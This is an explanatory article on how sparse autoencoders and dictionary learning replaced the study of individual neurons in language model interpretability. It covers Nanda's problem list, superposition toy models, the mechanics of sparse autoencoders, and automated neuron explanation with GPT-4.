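# How sparse dictionary learning displaced the study of individual neurons in language models

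## What the 2022 problem list asked about neurons

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a trained neural network's weights, and the numbers that pass through it, to work out how it arrives at its output. Early work dealt mostly with image classifiers, but by 2022 most of the field had turned to language models, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. In December of that year Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who had worked at Anthropic, began publishing *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts for newcomers who did not know where to start. Many of the problems were about single neurons.

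From late 2023, most of the effort that might have gone into those problems went into sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained on a model's activations to learn units other than its neurons. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) cites critics of the focus on neurons going back to 2018, as well as newer critics who find that sparse autoencoders do not always beat simpler baselines.

### Neurons and concepts

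The layers of a transformer, the design behind today's language models, all read from and write to the residual stream, which is the running sum of the layers' outputs. At each token, the residual stream is a vector, r. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on each token separately and hold about two thirds of a model's parameters. An MLP layer multiplies r by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to the size of r. A neuron is one entry of the hidden vector that the nonlinear function produces.

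Each neuron therefore has one input vector, w_in, and one output vector, w_out, both of them directions in the residual stream. Leaving aside a bias term and a rescaling of r, the arithmetic is short:

activation = Act(w_in · r)

output = w_out · Act(w_in · r)

The dot product w_in · r is large when r points along w_in. Act is a nonlinear function, GELU in many models, that returns roughly zero for clearly negative inputs and roughly the input itself for clearly positive ones. Its output is a single number, the activation. The neuron multiplies w_out by this number and adds the result to the residual stream. The layer's output is the sum of these contributions from all its neurons.

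*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual reason why one coordinate of a vector might mean something by itself. The coordinates of the residual stream have no special standing, because one could multiply the stream by any invertible matrix, undo the change where the next layer reads it, and leave the model's output exactly the same. This doesn't work in the hidden layer, because the nonlinear function acts on that layer's own coordinates. It is therefore plausible, though not guaranteed, that single neurons carry single meanings.

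Many newer models use gated layers, in which a neuron has two input vectors and writes Swish(w_gate · r) × (w_in · r) × w_out, where Swish is a smooth function much like GELU. Gerstner and Schütze still define a neuron as one hidden dimension of the MLP, but the two factors can each be positive or negative, and a neuron can behave quite differently in each of the four sign combinations.

A concept here is a property of text that a model may represent, such as "is French" or "is Python code". Most papers call it a "feature", a word that later also came to mean a unit of a sparse autoencoder. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) call a neuron monosemantic if it activates for exactly one concept and polysemantic if it activates for several unrelated ones. They add that the distinction depends on what one counts as a single concept.

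The standard example of a monosemantic neuron in a language model comes from Elhage and colleagues. In a one-layer model, they found a neuron that appears to fire on base64, an encoding that represents data as strings of mixed letters and digits and is often used in web addresses. They could check this guess against the weights because a neuron's output in a one-layer model goes straight to the logits, the scores from which the model computes the probability of each next token. This neuron raises the scores of mixed-case fragments and lowers those of common English words.

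The classic example of a polysemantic neuron is one in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) generated images that excite the neuron as strongly as possible and got whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a subtler property that they all share. They also explain that such neurons make a network's connections hard to interpret, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each represents 25 connections that can't be considered individually. Language models have polysemantic neurons too. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns per neuron in a small language model. One explanation for the observed polysemanticity is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer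 represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

### The list and its main tool

Nanda sorted the problems into nine categories, from circuits in toy language models to reinforcement learning. Jay Bailey then numbered them by category in *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems in Interpretability*, so that newcomers could find collaborators and avoid duplicating work. Most of the neuron problems are at the start of category 1, on toy models, and in category 9, on what language models learn in their MLP layers.

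Each problem was rated for difficulty from A to D. A problems were good first projects that would take someone with the basic skills a few days to two weeks. B problems would take at least several weeks but were still within a beginner's reach. C problems were harder or vaguer and could fill a two- to three-month internship. D problems were ambitious ideas that still needed scoping. Nanda starred the problems he found exciting.

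Neel Nanda argued for studying neurons mainly because so little was known about them. MLP layers held most of a transformer's parameters, yet as far as he knew, nobody had published a full explanation of even one neuron in a transformer. To help people get started, he built Neuroscope, a website with a page for every neuron in a range of small models. Each page shows the 20 texts that activate that neuron most strongly.

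The method behind the site is to run the model over a large body of text, record each neuron's activation at every token, keep the passages with the highest activations, and look for something they have in common. One neuron in a one-layer model, for instance, fires on the word "the" after "love", in what look like comments on arts-and-crafts blogs. A newcomer would browse the site's pages until they found a pattern, then test it by typing new text into an interactive version. In these models, only the text up to and including the highlighted token can affect the neuron's activation there.

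### The neuron problems

Problems 1.1 to 1.5 were about understanding individual neurons in depth. Problem 1.1, rated B to C, was to reverse engineer a single neuron in a one-layer model as far as possible, and 1.5, rated C, was to do the same in models with two or more layers. Nanda did not define success, but 1.2 gives a rough idea of what he wanted. The researcher picks a neuron that seems to represent some concept, uses the embedding and attention weights to work out which direction in the residual stream should activate it, and compares that direction with the neuron's actual input weights, w_in. Multiplying its output weights, w_out, by the matrix that produces the logits shows which next tokens the neuron promotes. An explanation that fit both the input and output weights would have been an answer, provided the preceding token alone could not explain the behaviour.

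Research on vision models offered a precedent. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that certain InceptionV1 neurons detect curves, and Nanda recommended the longer study of the same neurons as an example of how well a neuron can be understood. Images optimised to excite these neurons show curves, as do the photographs that excite them most, and the neurons also respond to artificial curves. When one rotates a photograph, one detector stops firing and the detector for the next angle starts. The other three arguments come from the weights. One can read a curve-detecting algorithm in them, later neurons that need curves use the output, and weights set by hand on the same principle largely reproduce the behaviour. Olah and colleagues concede that this evidence does not rule out the neurons also responding to some rare second stimulus. Language researchers could make little use of the first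 argument, because text is discrete and attempts to optimise it in the same way had mostly failed.

Problem 1.7 was a much smaller task, to find polysemantic neurons on Neuroscope and explore what is going on in them. Problem 1.8 was to find neurons whose behaviour a regular expression or a short program could match. A researcher could then test the match on far more text than anyone can read.

The aim of the largest group, problems 9.1 to 9.34, was to catalogue neurons. The first seven were all starred A problems, and the first of these was to explore neurons at random. Several of the neuron types to look for came from Elhage and colleagues, who had noticed that neurons near the input, in the middle and near the output of a large model tend to have different functions. Others were Nanda's guesses about what an MLP layer might be useful for.

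| Type of neuron | What it would do | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| De-tokenisation | In early layers, join tokens that belong together, such as "social" and "security" | 9.3 |
| Trigram | Fire on a pair of tokens and raise a likely third: "ice cream", then "sundae" | 9.4 |
| Re-tokenisation | In late layers, spell out a word in pieces: "n", "app", "ies" | 9.5 |
| Context | Fire throughout one kind of text, such as base64 | 9.6 |
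| Disambiguation | Separate "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, or the two meanings of "bat" | 9.22, 9.23 |
| Memory management | Erase a direction that later layers no longer need | 9.24 |
| Signal boosting | Strengthen a direction that is fading as the residual stream grows | 9.25 |
| Families | Do one job for each member of a set, such as months or programming languages | 9.28 |
| Attention-linked | Amplify or correct the output of an attention head | 9.29–9.32 |
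| Positional | Fire according to where a token stands in the text | 9.33 |

The weights alone suggest candidates for two of these types. If w_out points the opposite way from w_in, a neuron that detects a direction in the residual stream also subtracts that direction, as a neuron that erases it would. If the two vectors point the same way, the neuron strengthens the signal. Problems 9.24 and 9.25 therefore involve selecting neurons by the angle between the vectors, then examining the texts to see whether those neurons have anything in common.

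Problems 9.13 to 9.21 start from a long list of concepts that a model might be expected to track, including ends of sentences, years, phone numbers, names of monarchs, HTML tags and the level of indentation in Python. The task is to find neurons that match them. Nanda preferred concepts that software can detect automatically, because a researcher can then compare the neuron with the concept over a whole corpus. A good answer was a neuron whose proposed explanation had survived a serious attempt to disprove it. In problems 9.8 and 9.9, the task is to find neurons whose obvious explanation turns out to be wrong.

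A complete catalogue was never realistic for larger models. *Exploring Llama-3-8B MLP Neurons* describes a dataset with 32 text snippets for each of that model's 458,752 MLP neurons. One person spending two minutes on each neuron would need about 15,000 hours to get through them all.

The case for neurons depends most on Problem 9.44, which asks for neurons that are monosemantic, or mostly so, over their entire range of activation, including weak firings. Nanda suggested an automatic test for the concept, and the measures that Gurnee and colleagues used a few months later show what can be learned from such a test. If a neuron thought to represent "is French" also fires on much text that is not French, it is polysemantic or represents something broader. If it fails to fire on much of the French text, it may represent something narrower, such as French nouns. The candidates that Gurnee and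 colleagues found, mostly in middle layers, looked monosemantic, but they held that existing methods could not yet establish this conclusively.

Problem 9.51 compares models that use two different activation functions, GELU and SoLU. Elhage and colleagues had replaced GELU with SoLU, which multiplies each value by its softmax weight. These weights add up to 1 and go mostly to the largest values in the layer, so large values suppress small ones: (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A concept spread thinly over many neurons shrinks, while a concept on a single neuron keeps its strength, so Elhage and colleagues hoped that training would push concepts onto single neurons. To test this, they had human raters count a neuron as interpretable if one rule covered at least 80% of its strongest firings. Nanda had trained pairs of toy models, one GELU and one SoLU, from the same starting weights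 and on the same data in the same order. Problem 9.51 was to find the percentage of neurons in each model that met the 80% criterion, and Problem 9.52 was to find a better criterion.

### Doubts within the list

Nanda gave more than one reason for looking at neurons, and the reasons are not fully consistent. One was to learn which concepts a model contains. For that purpose neurons are, in his words, "just a means to an end", and it hardly matters whether a given one is monosemantic. Another was to reverse engineer the computation, for which it matters a great deal whether a concept is represented by one neuron, a few, or an arbitrary direction across the whole layer. He did not claim to know which of these was typical. Problem 9.46 is to find a concept that several neurons seem to share, and 9.48 is to find one so diffuse that no single neuron responds to it strongly.

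He also acknowledged the limits of top-activating examples. A consistent pattern in them is decent evidence that the neuron responds strongly to a concept, but little evidence that it responds only to that concept. Readers guess too broadly (cutlery, when the neuron fires on forks) or too narrowly (romance novels, when it fires on fiction and the dataset happened to contain mostly romance). The choice of texts can also mislead. Other researchers had found neurons in BERT, an earlier language model, that seemed to have one clear meaning within each dataset but a different meaning from one dataset to the next, and problem 9.58 is to replicate this finding. He therefore advised trying to falsify every hypothesis by swapping words for synonyms, cutting off the start of the passage or replacing tokens at random. He also advised ablating the neuron where its concept should matter and checking whether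 the predictions get worse.

Gated models add a problem missing from the list. Gerstner and Schütze examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open language model, whose output vector closely matches the token "again". When both factors of its activation are positive, the strongest examples show no obvious pattern; the top two fall on "door" and on the end of "volcanoes". The link to "again" appears only when both factors are negative, which happens 17.34% of the time. In those cases, the strongest examples are places where "again" would be a natural next word, such as after "once". A Neuroscope-style page, which ranks texts by the neuron's overall activation, would not have shown these examples.

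Near the end of the list, in problem 9.59, Nanda proposed an experiment that gave up the neuron as the unit of study. It would apply dimensionality reduction to neuron activations over a lot of text and test whether the resulting directions are easier to interpret. He thought non-negative matrix factorisation was the most promising method because it tends to give sparse results, with most entries at or near zero. It takes a table with a row for every token and a column for every neuron, and approximates it as the product of two smaller tables without negative entries. One lists a modest number of directions, each a weighted mix of neurons, and the other gives the strength of each direction at each token. Because GELU activations can be negative, he suggested splitting every column into a positive and a negative part.

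In July 2024 he added a note to the series saying it was fairly out of date, and gave the absence of sparse autoencoders as an example. A sparse autoencoder is a one-hidden-layer network trained on the same kind of table, but it learns more directions than the layer has dimensions and rebuilds the activations at each token from only a few of those directions.

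## Theory and toy models: why single neurons looked like the wrong unit

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explained why one would expect a layer to contain more meaningful directions than neurons. They published it about three months before Nanda's list, and they believed its small networks provided the first unambiguous demonstration of superposition.

### The argument

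The theory starts from the claim that a model represents each concept as a direction in a layer's activation space. If concept 1 has strength x₁ and direction W₁, concept 2 has strength x₂ and direction W₂, and so on, the layer's activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, vectors that represent single words. If you take the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", you get roughly the vector for "queen". There is also a theoretical reason to expect directions. A layer begins by taking dot products, so a neuron can pick out a concept in one step if the previous layer represents it as a direction. Reading a nonlinear representation would take several layers, and Elhage and colleagues suspect that models mostly don't use such representations for this reason. On this view, a monosemantic neuron is the special case in which a concept's direction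 lies along a single coordinate.

Concepts are also sparse, meaning each is absent from most text, and there are many of them. Few tokens refer to Martin Luther King or belong to a clause describing music. Language models even store information about people with a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably make up far less than one token in a million. No layer has enough neurons to reserve one for each such person.

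A model may be able to represent more concepts than it has dimensions. A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but the number of almost perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with m. These directions overlap slightly, which causes interference. When one concept is present, the dot product with every overlapping direction is slightly off zero, as if other concepts were faintly present too. If concepts are sparse, several rarely interfere at once, and a nonlinear function can remove small errors. Training should then favour overlapping directions, because representing more concepts improves the model's predictions by more than the interference harms them.

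If this is right, a concept is typically spread over many neurons, and the texts that activate a neuron relate to a mixture of concepts because it typically takes part in many of them. Problems 9.1 to 9.34 were meant to begin a catalogue of neurons, but even a complete one would not be a catalogue of concepts, because there are more concepts than neurons.

However, an MLP layer's nonlinear function gives training some reason to align concepts with neurons, which is why Elhage and colleagues call the neurons a privileged basis. The function does not guarantee this alignment.

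### The toy model

To see whether training really produces superposition, Elhage and colleagues built a network whose concepts they knew in advance. Its input is a list x of n numbers, one per concept. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and tries to rebuild it:

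h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Column i of W is the direction for concept i, and the model uses the transpose of W to reconstruct the concepts. Training minimises Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², the squared error weighted by each concept's importance Iᵢ, which represents how useful the concept would be to a real model.

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five concepts of decreasing importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were dense, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU, trained on 20 concepts in five dimensions, represented only the five most important, however sparse the inputs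 were.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through an example that shows why sparsity matters. Two concepts share one dimension, and each is present with probability p and always has strength 1. One concept adds 1 to the single number h and the other subtracts 1. ReLU(h) then recovers the first and ReLU(−h) the second, except when both are present and cancel out. The expected squared error is 2p². Storing one concept perfectly and always guessing zero for the other gives an error of p. If each concept is present 1% of the time, the errors are 0.0002 and 0.01, so sharing the dimension makes the error fifty times smaller. If each is present half the time, sharing brings no gain. The ReLU is essential because the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each concept, however rare the concepts are.

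This also explains why concepts form opposite pairs. When only one concept is present, its dot product with its opposite is negative, and ReLU sets it to zero, so the overlap adds no error. A negative bias can also remove small positive overlaps, but it shrinks the true signal.

Elhage and colleagues then varied the sparsity and the relative importance of the second concept. After training, the model either didn't represent the second concept, represented it in the same dimension as the first, or used the whole dimension for it. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp, so the researchers compared the effect to a phase change, such as ice melting.

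With 400 equally important concepts and 30 dimensions, regular shapes appeared. To find them, Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each concept had to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. The fraction is 1 for a concept at right angles to all the others and 1/2 for a member of an opposite pair. As the concepts became sparser, the fractions clustered at a few values, among them 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5, which correspond to tetrahedra, triangles, pairs and pentagons. Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem in chemistry, which is to arrange points that repel each other on a sphere. Correlations between concepts changed the arrangement. In small models, concepts that always occurred together ended up at right angles where there was room, and concepts that never occurred together in opposite directions.

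Researchers from Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated many of these results. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) also found, in a different toy model, that sparser inputs led to more superposition. The geometric shapes are less robust. Shi and colleagues point out that the second model favours one large block of overlapping concepts in cases where the ReLU network forms small polygons and polyhedra. Elhage and colleagues had themselves called the geometry almost "too elegant to be true", and thought it was at least partly a quirk of their model.

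### Neurons in the toy model

So far the toy model has no neurons in the sense relevant to Nanda's list, because its hidden layer has no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to that layer and trained networks with ten concepts and five neurons.

When each concept was present at least half the time, every neuron was monosemantic. When concepts were present between 20% and 50% of the time, three neurons represented one concept each, and the other two encoded three more in a kind of binary code, using one neuron, the other, or both. Once concepts were present 4% of the time or less, each of the ten concepts corresponded to a pair of neurons. A weakness of this network as a model is that the hidden ReLU serves no purpose and only interferes with copying the input. If the network is given a bias, it will keep all the neurons in the range where the ReLU has no effect.

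The next task removed that weakness. Its inputs ranged from −1 to 1, and the network had to output their absolute values. Without superposition, this takes two neurons per concept, one for ReLU(x) and one for ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons could handle 20 concepts exactly. Elhage and colleagues trained 40-neuron networks on 100 concepts. When each concept was present 30% of the time, all the neurons were monosemantic. At 10% a few were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1% all were highly polysemantic. The networks were therefore computing with overlapping concepts as well as storing them.

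At intermediate densities, many neurons had a large weight for one concept and small weights for several others. Such a neuron's strongest activations would nearly all come from its main concept, while its weaker ones would come from a mix of concepts. Elhage and colleagues noted that this resembles what researchers had found in language models. It also helps explain why problem 9.44 required a neuron to be monosemantic over its whole range.

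Elhage and colleagues cite two observations as evidence that real networks behave like the toy ones. InceptionV1 has a larger share of polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where concepts are more specific and so presumably rarer. Neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic, which the theory would predict if that layer separates rare cases such as "die" in German and "die" in Afrikaans. But both observations were already known, and nobody had measured how sparse a real model's concepts are, so they are weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

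### How a sparse autoencoder works

Elhage and colleagues saw three ways to handle superposition: train models that don't have it, find the directions that represent features in an ordinary model after training, or combine the two. Most later work took the second approach.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, describe each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list. The researcher has many of these vectors and has to find both the directions and the weights. This problem is called sparse dictionary learning, and vision researchers had studied it since the 1990s. Even if the directions are known, finding the weights means solving for more unknowns than there are equations, which is possible only because most of the weights are zero.

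A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a fast, approximate way of solving this. In the version described by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, the encoder takes a layer's activation vector x at one token and computes

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + b_e)

It first subtracts a learned bias b. Each row of W_e is a direction, and multiplying by W_e takes the dot product of the remaining vector with every row. The second bias, b_e, can act as a threshold, since a negative entry means that the dot product has to exceed a certain size before the ReLU lets anything through. The result, f, has one entry for each dictionary feature, and the dictionary can be many times larger than the layer. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector:

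x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each dᵢ is the direction of dictionary feature i and has length 1. Training adjusts the directions, W_e and the biases to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λΣ|fᵢ|

over a very large number of tokens, 8 billion in the case of Bricken and colleagues. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, charges for activity, and λ sets the price. Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for. It never sees the text, only the activations.

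A small calculation shows how the penalty leads to meaningful directions. Suppose that a concept's direction lies halfway between two neurons, so that the vector to be rebuilt is (0.71, 0.71), which has length 1. Rebuilding it from the two neurons' own directions takes two activations of 0.71 and incurs a penalty of about 1.41λ. A dictionary feature along the concept's direction needs one activation of 1, which reduces the penalty to λ. The directions must have a fixed length because otherwise, as Cunningham and colleagues explain, the SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by making its directions longer and its activations smaller.

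Although more powerful dictionary learning methods exist, Bricken and colleagues preferred the SAE after trying several classic ones. It can handle very large datasets, and a more powerful method might find concepts in the activations that the model itself cannot extract. An SAE's encoder is a linear map followed by a ReLU, much like an MLP layer, so it should separate overlapping concepts about as well as the model does.

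### Three directions in two dimensions

The smallest case that cannot avoid overlap in a plane has three concepts and two dimensions. Place their directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. Suppose an SAE has already found them and uses them in both its encoder and decoder, as the SAEs of Cunningham and colleagues do. Suppose also that both biases are zero.

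| Concepts present, each at strength 1 | Activation vector x | Dot products with d₁, d₂, d₃ | After ReLU | Rebuilt vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) |

With one concept present, the interference is negative, ReLU removes it, and recovery is exact. With two, each concept's direction reduces the other's dot product by 0.5. The SAE identifies the right two concepts but at half their strength, so the rebuilt vector has the right direction but half the true length. With all three present, the directions cancel and the activation vector is the same as with no concepts present, so no decoder could tell the two cases apart.

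How much this matters depends on how often concepts occur together. If each of the three is present on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, only about 1% of the tokens with at least one concept have two or more. If each is present on half of tokens, the figure is 57%.

In the two-concept case, a stronger method could recover both concepts at full strength. The weights (1, 1, 0) rebuild x exactly, and the only other exact solutions add the same amount to all three weights, so a search for the smallest exact solution without negative weights would find (1, 1, 0). An SAE doesn't search, because it computes its weights in a single pass through its encoder. Shi and colleagues collect theoretical results that show the same gap in general. To recover every combination of k active concepts, a single linear map needs a number of dimensions that grows almost with the square of k, whereas a suitable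 search can work with a number roughly proportional to k.

The table leaves out the L1 penalty. With one concept present at strength 1 and an activation of f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. For λ = 0.2, the best activation is 0.9. So the L1 penalty makes even an SAE with perfect directions underestimate how strongly a concept is present.

### Early tests on known directions

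The calculation above takes the directions as given, but an SAE has to learn them. An early test of whether it can appeared in 2022 in *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a post by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture.

They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space and made artificial activation vectors by adding about five of them at a time, at random strengths. To make the data more realistic, some directions appeared more often than others, and some tended to appear together. They then trained SAEs on the vectors alone. To score an SAE, they found the closest learned direction to each true one, took the cosine of the angle between them, and averaged the results. A score of 1 means the SAE found every direction exactly.

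The SAEs recovered nearly all of the directions. This somewhat surprised the team, who had thought an SAE might well rebuild the vectors accurately from the wrong directions. That did happen when the L1 penalty was too small, so low reconstruction error alone doesn't show that an SAE has found the right directions. The SAEs recovered the directions with penalties from about 0.03 to 0.3 and dictionaries from one to eight times the size of the true list, although larger dictionaries needed larger penalties. Other researchers have since replicated the toy results.

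Nobody has a list of a real model's true directions, so Conjecture's team looked for signs of success that do not depend on one. One sign was agreement between separately trained SAEs, since two dictionaries that both contain the true directions should match closely, while incorrect dictionaries can differ in many ways. In the toy data, agreement was highest at about the right dictionary size and penalty. Another sign was dictionary features that never fire, which began to appear in the toy data when the dictionary was larger than the true list.

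When the team trained SAEs on the MLP activations of a language model with 31 million parameters, both signs looked different than they had in the toy data. Dictionaries of different sizes learned quite different features, and even the largest dictionary had no features that never activated. Taken at face value, the second result implied more than 100,000 concepts in a model whose residual stream has 256 dimensions. The team called this evidence very weak, and Sharkey later regretted giving a number because many readers took it too seriously.

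He suspected that the SAEs had not trained for long enough. In a follow-up on a much smaller language model, with a residual stream of only 16 dimensions, the plots looked much more like those for toy data. But the team had also suggested earlier that language models may not have consistent true directions to find, a problem that more training would not fix. The first detailed studies of SAEs on language models, in 2023, judged dictionary features mainly by how interpretable they were, which does not require knowing the true directions.

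### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, because when there are more concepts than neurons, some neurons have to respond to several concepts. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two neurons can represent two concepts whose directions are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Both neurons respond to both concepts, yet the concepts don't interfere, and rotating the axes separates them perfectly. Shi and colleagues use this case to argue that superposition should be defined by overlap between the concepts' directions rather than by how neurons respond. Gurnee and colleagues make the same distinction, though they interpret their own results as evidence of real superposition, at least in early layers.

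Chance can also produce polysemantic neurons. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with enough neurons to give every concept its own. Even in these networks, random starting weights sometimes push several concepts towards the same neuron, and training noise or a sparsity penalty can then keep them there.

Bricken and colleagues found another cause of polysemantic neurons when they tried to train models without superposition. Even when they allowed only one neuron to fire at a time, the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a model that has one neuron, which either fires or doesn't, and four equally common concepts, A to D. Exactly one concept is present at a time, and each determines a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and can otherwise only narrow the next token to three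 options, for an average cross-entropy loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for A and B, the model can always narrow the next token to two options, which gives a lower loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. Since language models are trained on cross-entropy loss, Bricken and colleagues gave up on preventing polysemantic neurons through a model's design and turned to SAEs.

Researchers do not quite agree on what to call this last case. Bricken and colleagues call it polysemanticity without superposition, whereas Gurnee and colleagues count it as a form of superposition when a neuron represents several concepts that no other neuron represents.

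A neuron that responds to a mixture of concepts is hard to interpret whatever the cause, but the cause matters more when choosing an alternative to neurons. If a model's concepts were merely rotated away from its neurons, there would be no more concepts than dimensions, and a method that finds that many directions would be enough. Researchers need a dictionary larger than the layer only if the concepts are in superposition, because they then outnumber the dimensions.

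The theory also allows for neurons that represent a single concept. In the toy networks, concepts that were common or important enough had their own neurons, even while others shared. "Is French" is far more common in most training data than any one minor public figure, so it could plausibly have its own neuron, and the monosemantic candidates that Gurnee and colleagues found included neurons of this kind. Determining how many neurons in a real model are like this requires studying real models.

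### Do real models have a list of directions?

In the toy experiments, a true list of directions existed because the researchers wrote it. An SAE trained on a language model will also return a list of directions, whether or not a true list exists for that model.

Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a concept, which is part of the difficulty. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and preferred to call a concept a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. Some of what models represent may not correspond to single directions. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent certain quantities along curves and certain concepts in several dimensions. An SAE can only approximate a curve, using several separate directions.

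Even where single directions exist, accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that an SAE has found them. Suppose that two concepts have directions at right angles and always occur together, each at strength 1. Two separate dictionary features would incur a penalty of 2λ, while one feature pointing between them would reconstruct the same vector with a penalty of about 1.41λ. Merging the concepts therefore lowers the penalty, whereas in the earlier example the true direction had the lower penalty. Sharkey suspected that SAEs also make the opposite error. In his later comments on the 2022 work, he wrote that their features were probably too fine-grained and probably not the ones that matter most to the model's computation.

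*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) is a more direct challenge, reporting that standard measures of SAE quality are broadly similar for trained and randomly initialized transformers across model sizes and layers. A random transformer has learned no concepts, but its activations still depend on the text, which may explain some of the structure the SAE finds. Good scores on these measures therefore cannot show that a model learned a particular set of directions in training.

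In 2023, Bricken and colleagues did not claim to know whether models really consist of such features or whether the features are only a convenient description. But they found similar features in different models, and took this as a sign that the features were more than an artefact of any one model.

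## Ratings by people and by language models: neurons against dictionary features

The test that persuaded most researchers to switch to SAEs was how well someone could explain what each unit responds to. In September and October 2023, two teams reported that dictionary features did much better on this test than the units they might replace. Some of the ratings came from people and the rest from other language models. Researchers had begun collecting such ratings the year before, for neurons alone.

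### People rating neurons

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues collected human ratings to test whether SoLU made neurons easier to interpret. They drew 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one at each of five sizes, from a single layer up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. They took another 60 from a control model, for a total of 660. Some of the researchers rated the neurons themselves, without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they spent one or two minutes reading about 20 passages on which it fired strongly, then decided whether a single rule covered at least 80% of the strongest firings.

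About 35% of the neurons in ordinary models passed, compared with about 60% in SoLU models with up to 40 layers. The advantage was much smaller at 64 layers, where 42% of SoLU neurons and 33% of ordinary ones passed. Elhage and colleagues thought this might be because neurons in large models represent more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to recognise in two minutes.

The three raters disagreed about ordinary neurons. One passed about 20% of them and the other two passed about 40%, but all three passed about 60% of SoLU neurons. The stricter rater was less willing to ignore weak firings.

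SoLU alone made a model perform like an ordinary one 30–50% smaller. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales the activations after SoLU, removed this penalty. But Elhage and colleagues came to believe that this step also allowed superposition to return. A model could still spread a concept over many weakly firing neurons, because the rescaling would undo SoLU's shrinking of their activations, and a rater who saw only the strongest firings would not notice. In a note added later, they wrote that they had become more pessimistic about their measure. A neuron that looks monosemantic when it fires strongly may not be monosemantic in general, especially in a model designed to make strong firings easy to interpret.

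The interpretability illusion, the BERT result that Nanda wanted newcomers to replicate, is a related problem. For example, a neuron might fire on both recipes and football scores. Its 20 strongest examples would all be recipes in a collection of cooking blogs and all be scores in a collection of sports reports. A reader of either set would see a perfect pattern and have no reason to doubt it. Sampling weaker firings from the same collection might not reveal the other concept, because it may hardly occur there.

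### GPT-4 explains GPT-2

In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues handed both the explaining and the rating to GPT-4. They published the results as OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), with an explanation and a score for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure, which most later work adapted:

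1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and record the neuron's activation at every token.
2. Show GPT-4 the 20 texts with the highest activations and ask for a short explanation of what the neuron fires on.
3. Give the explanation to a second copy of GPT-4, called the simulator, and ask it to predict the neuron's activation at each token of some text.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This is the neuron's automated interpretability score.

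A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and a score of 0 means the two have no linear relation. Strong firings affect the score most. Suppose a neuron's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the explanation accounts only for the strong firing, so the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is still 0.97, so missing the weak firing would barely lower the score, even if that firing belonged to an unrelated concept.

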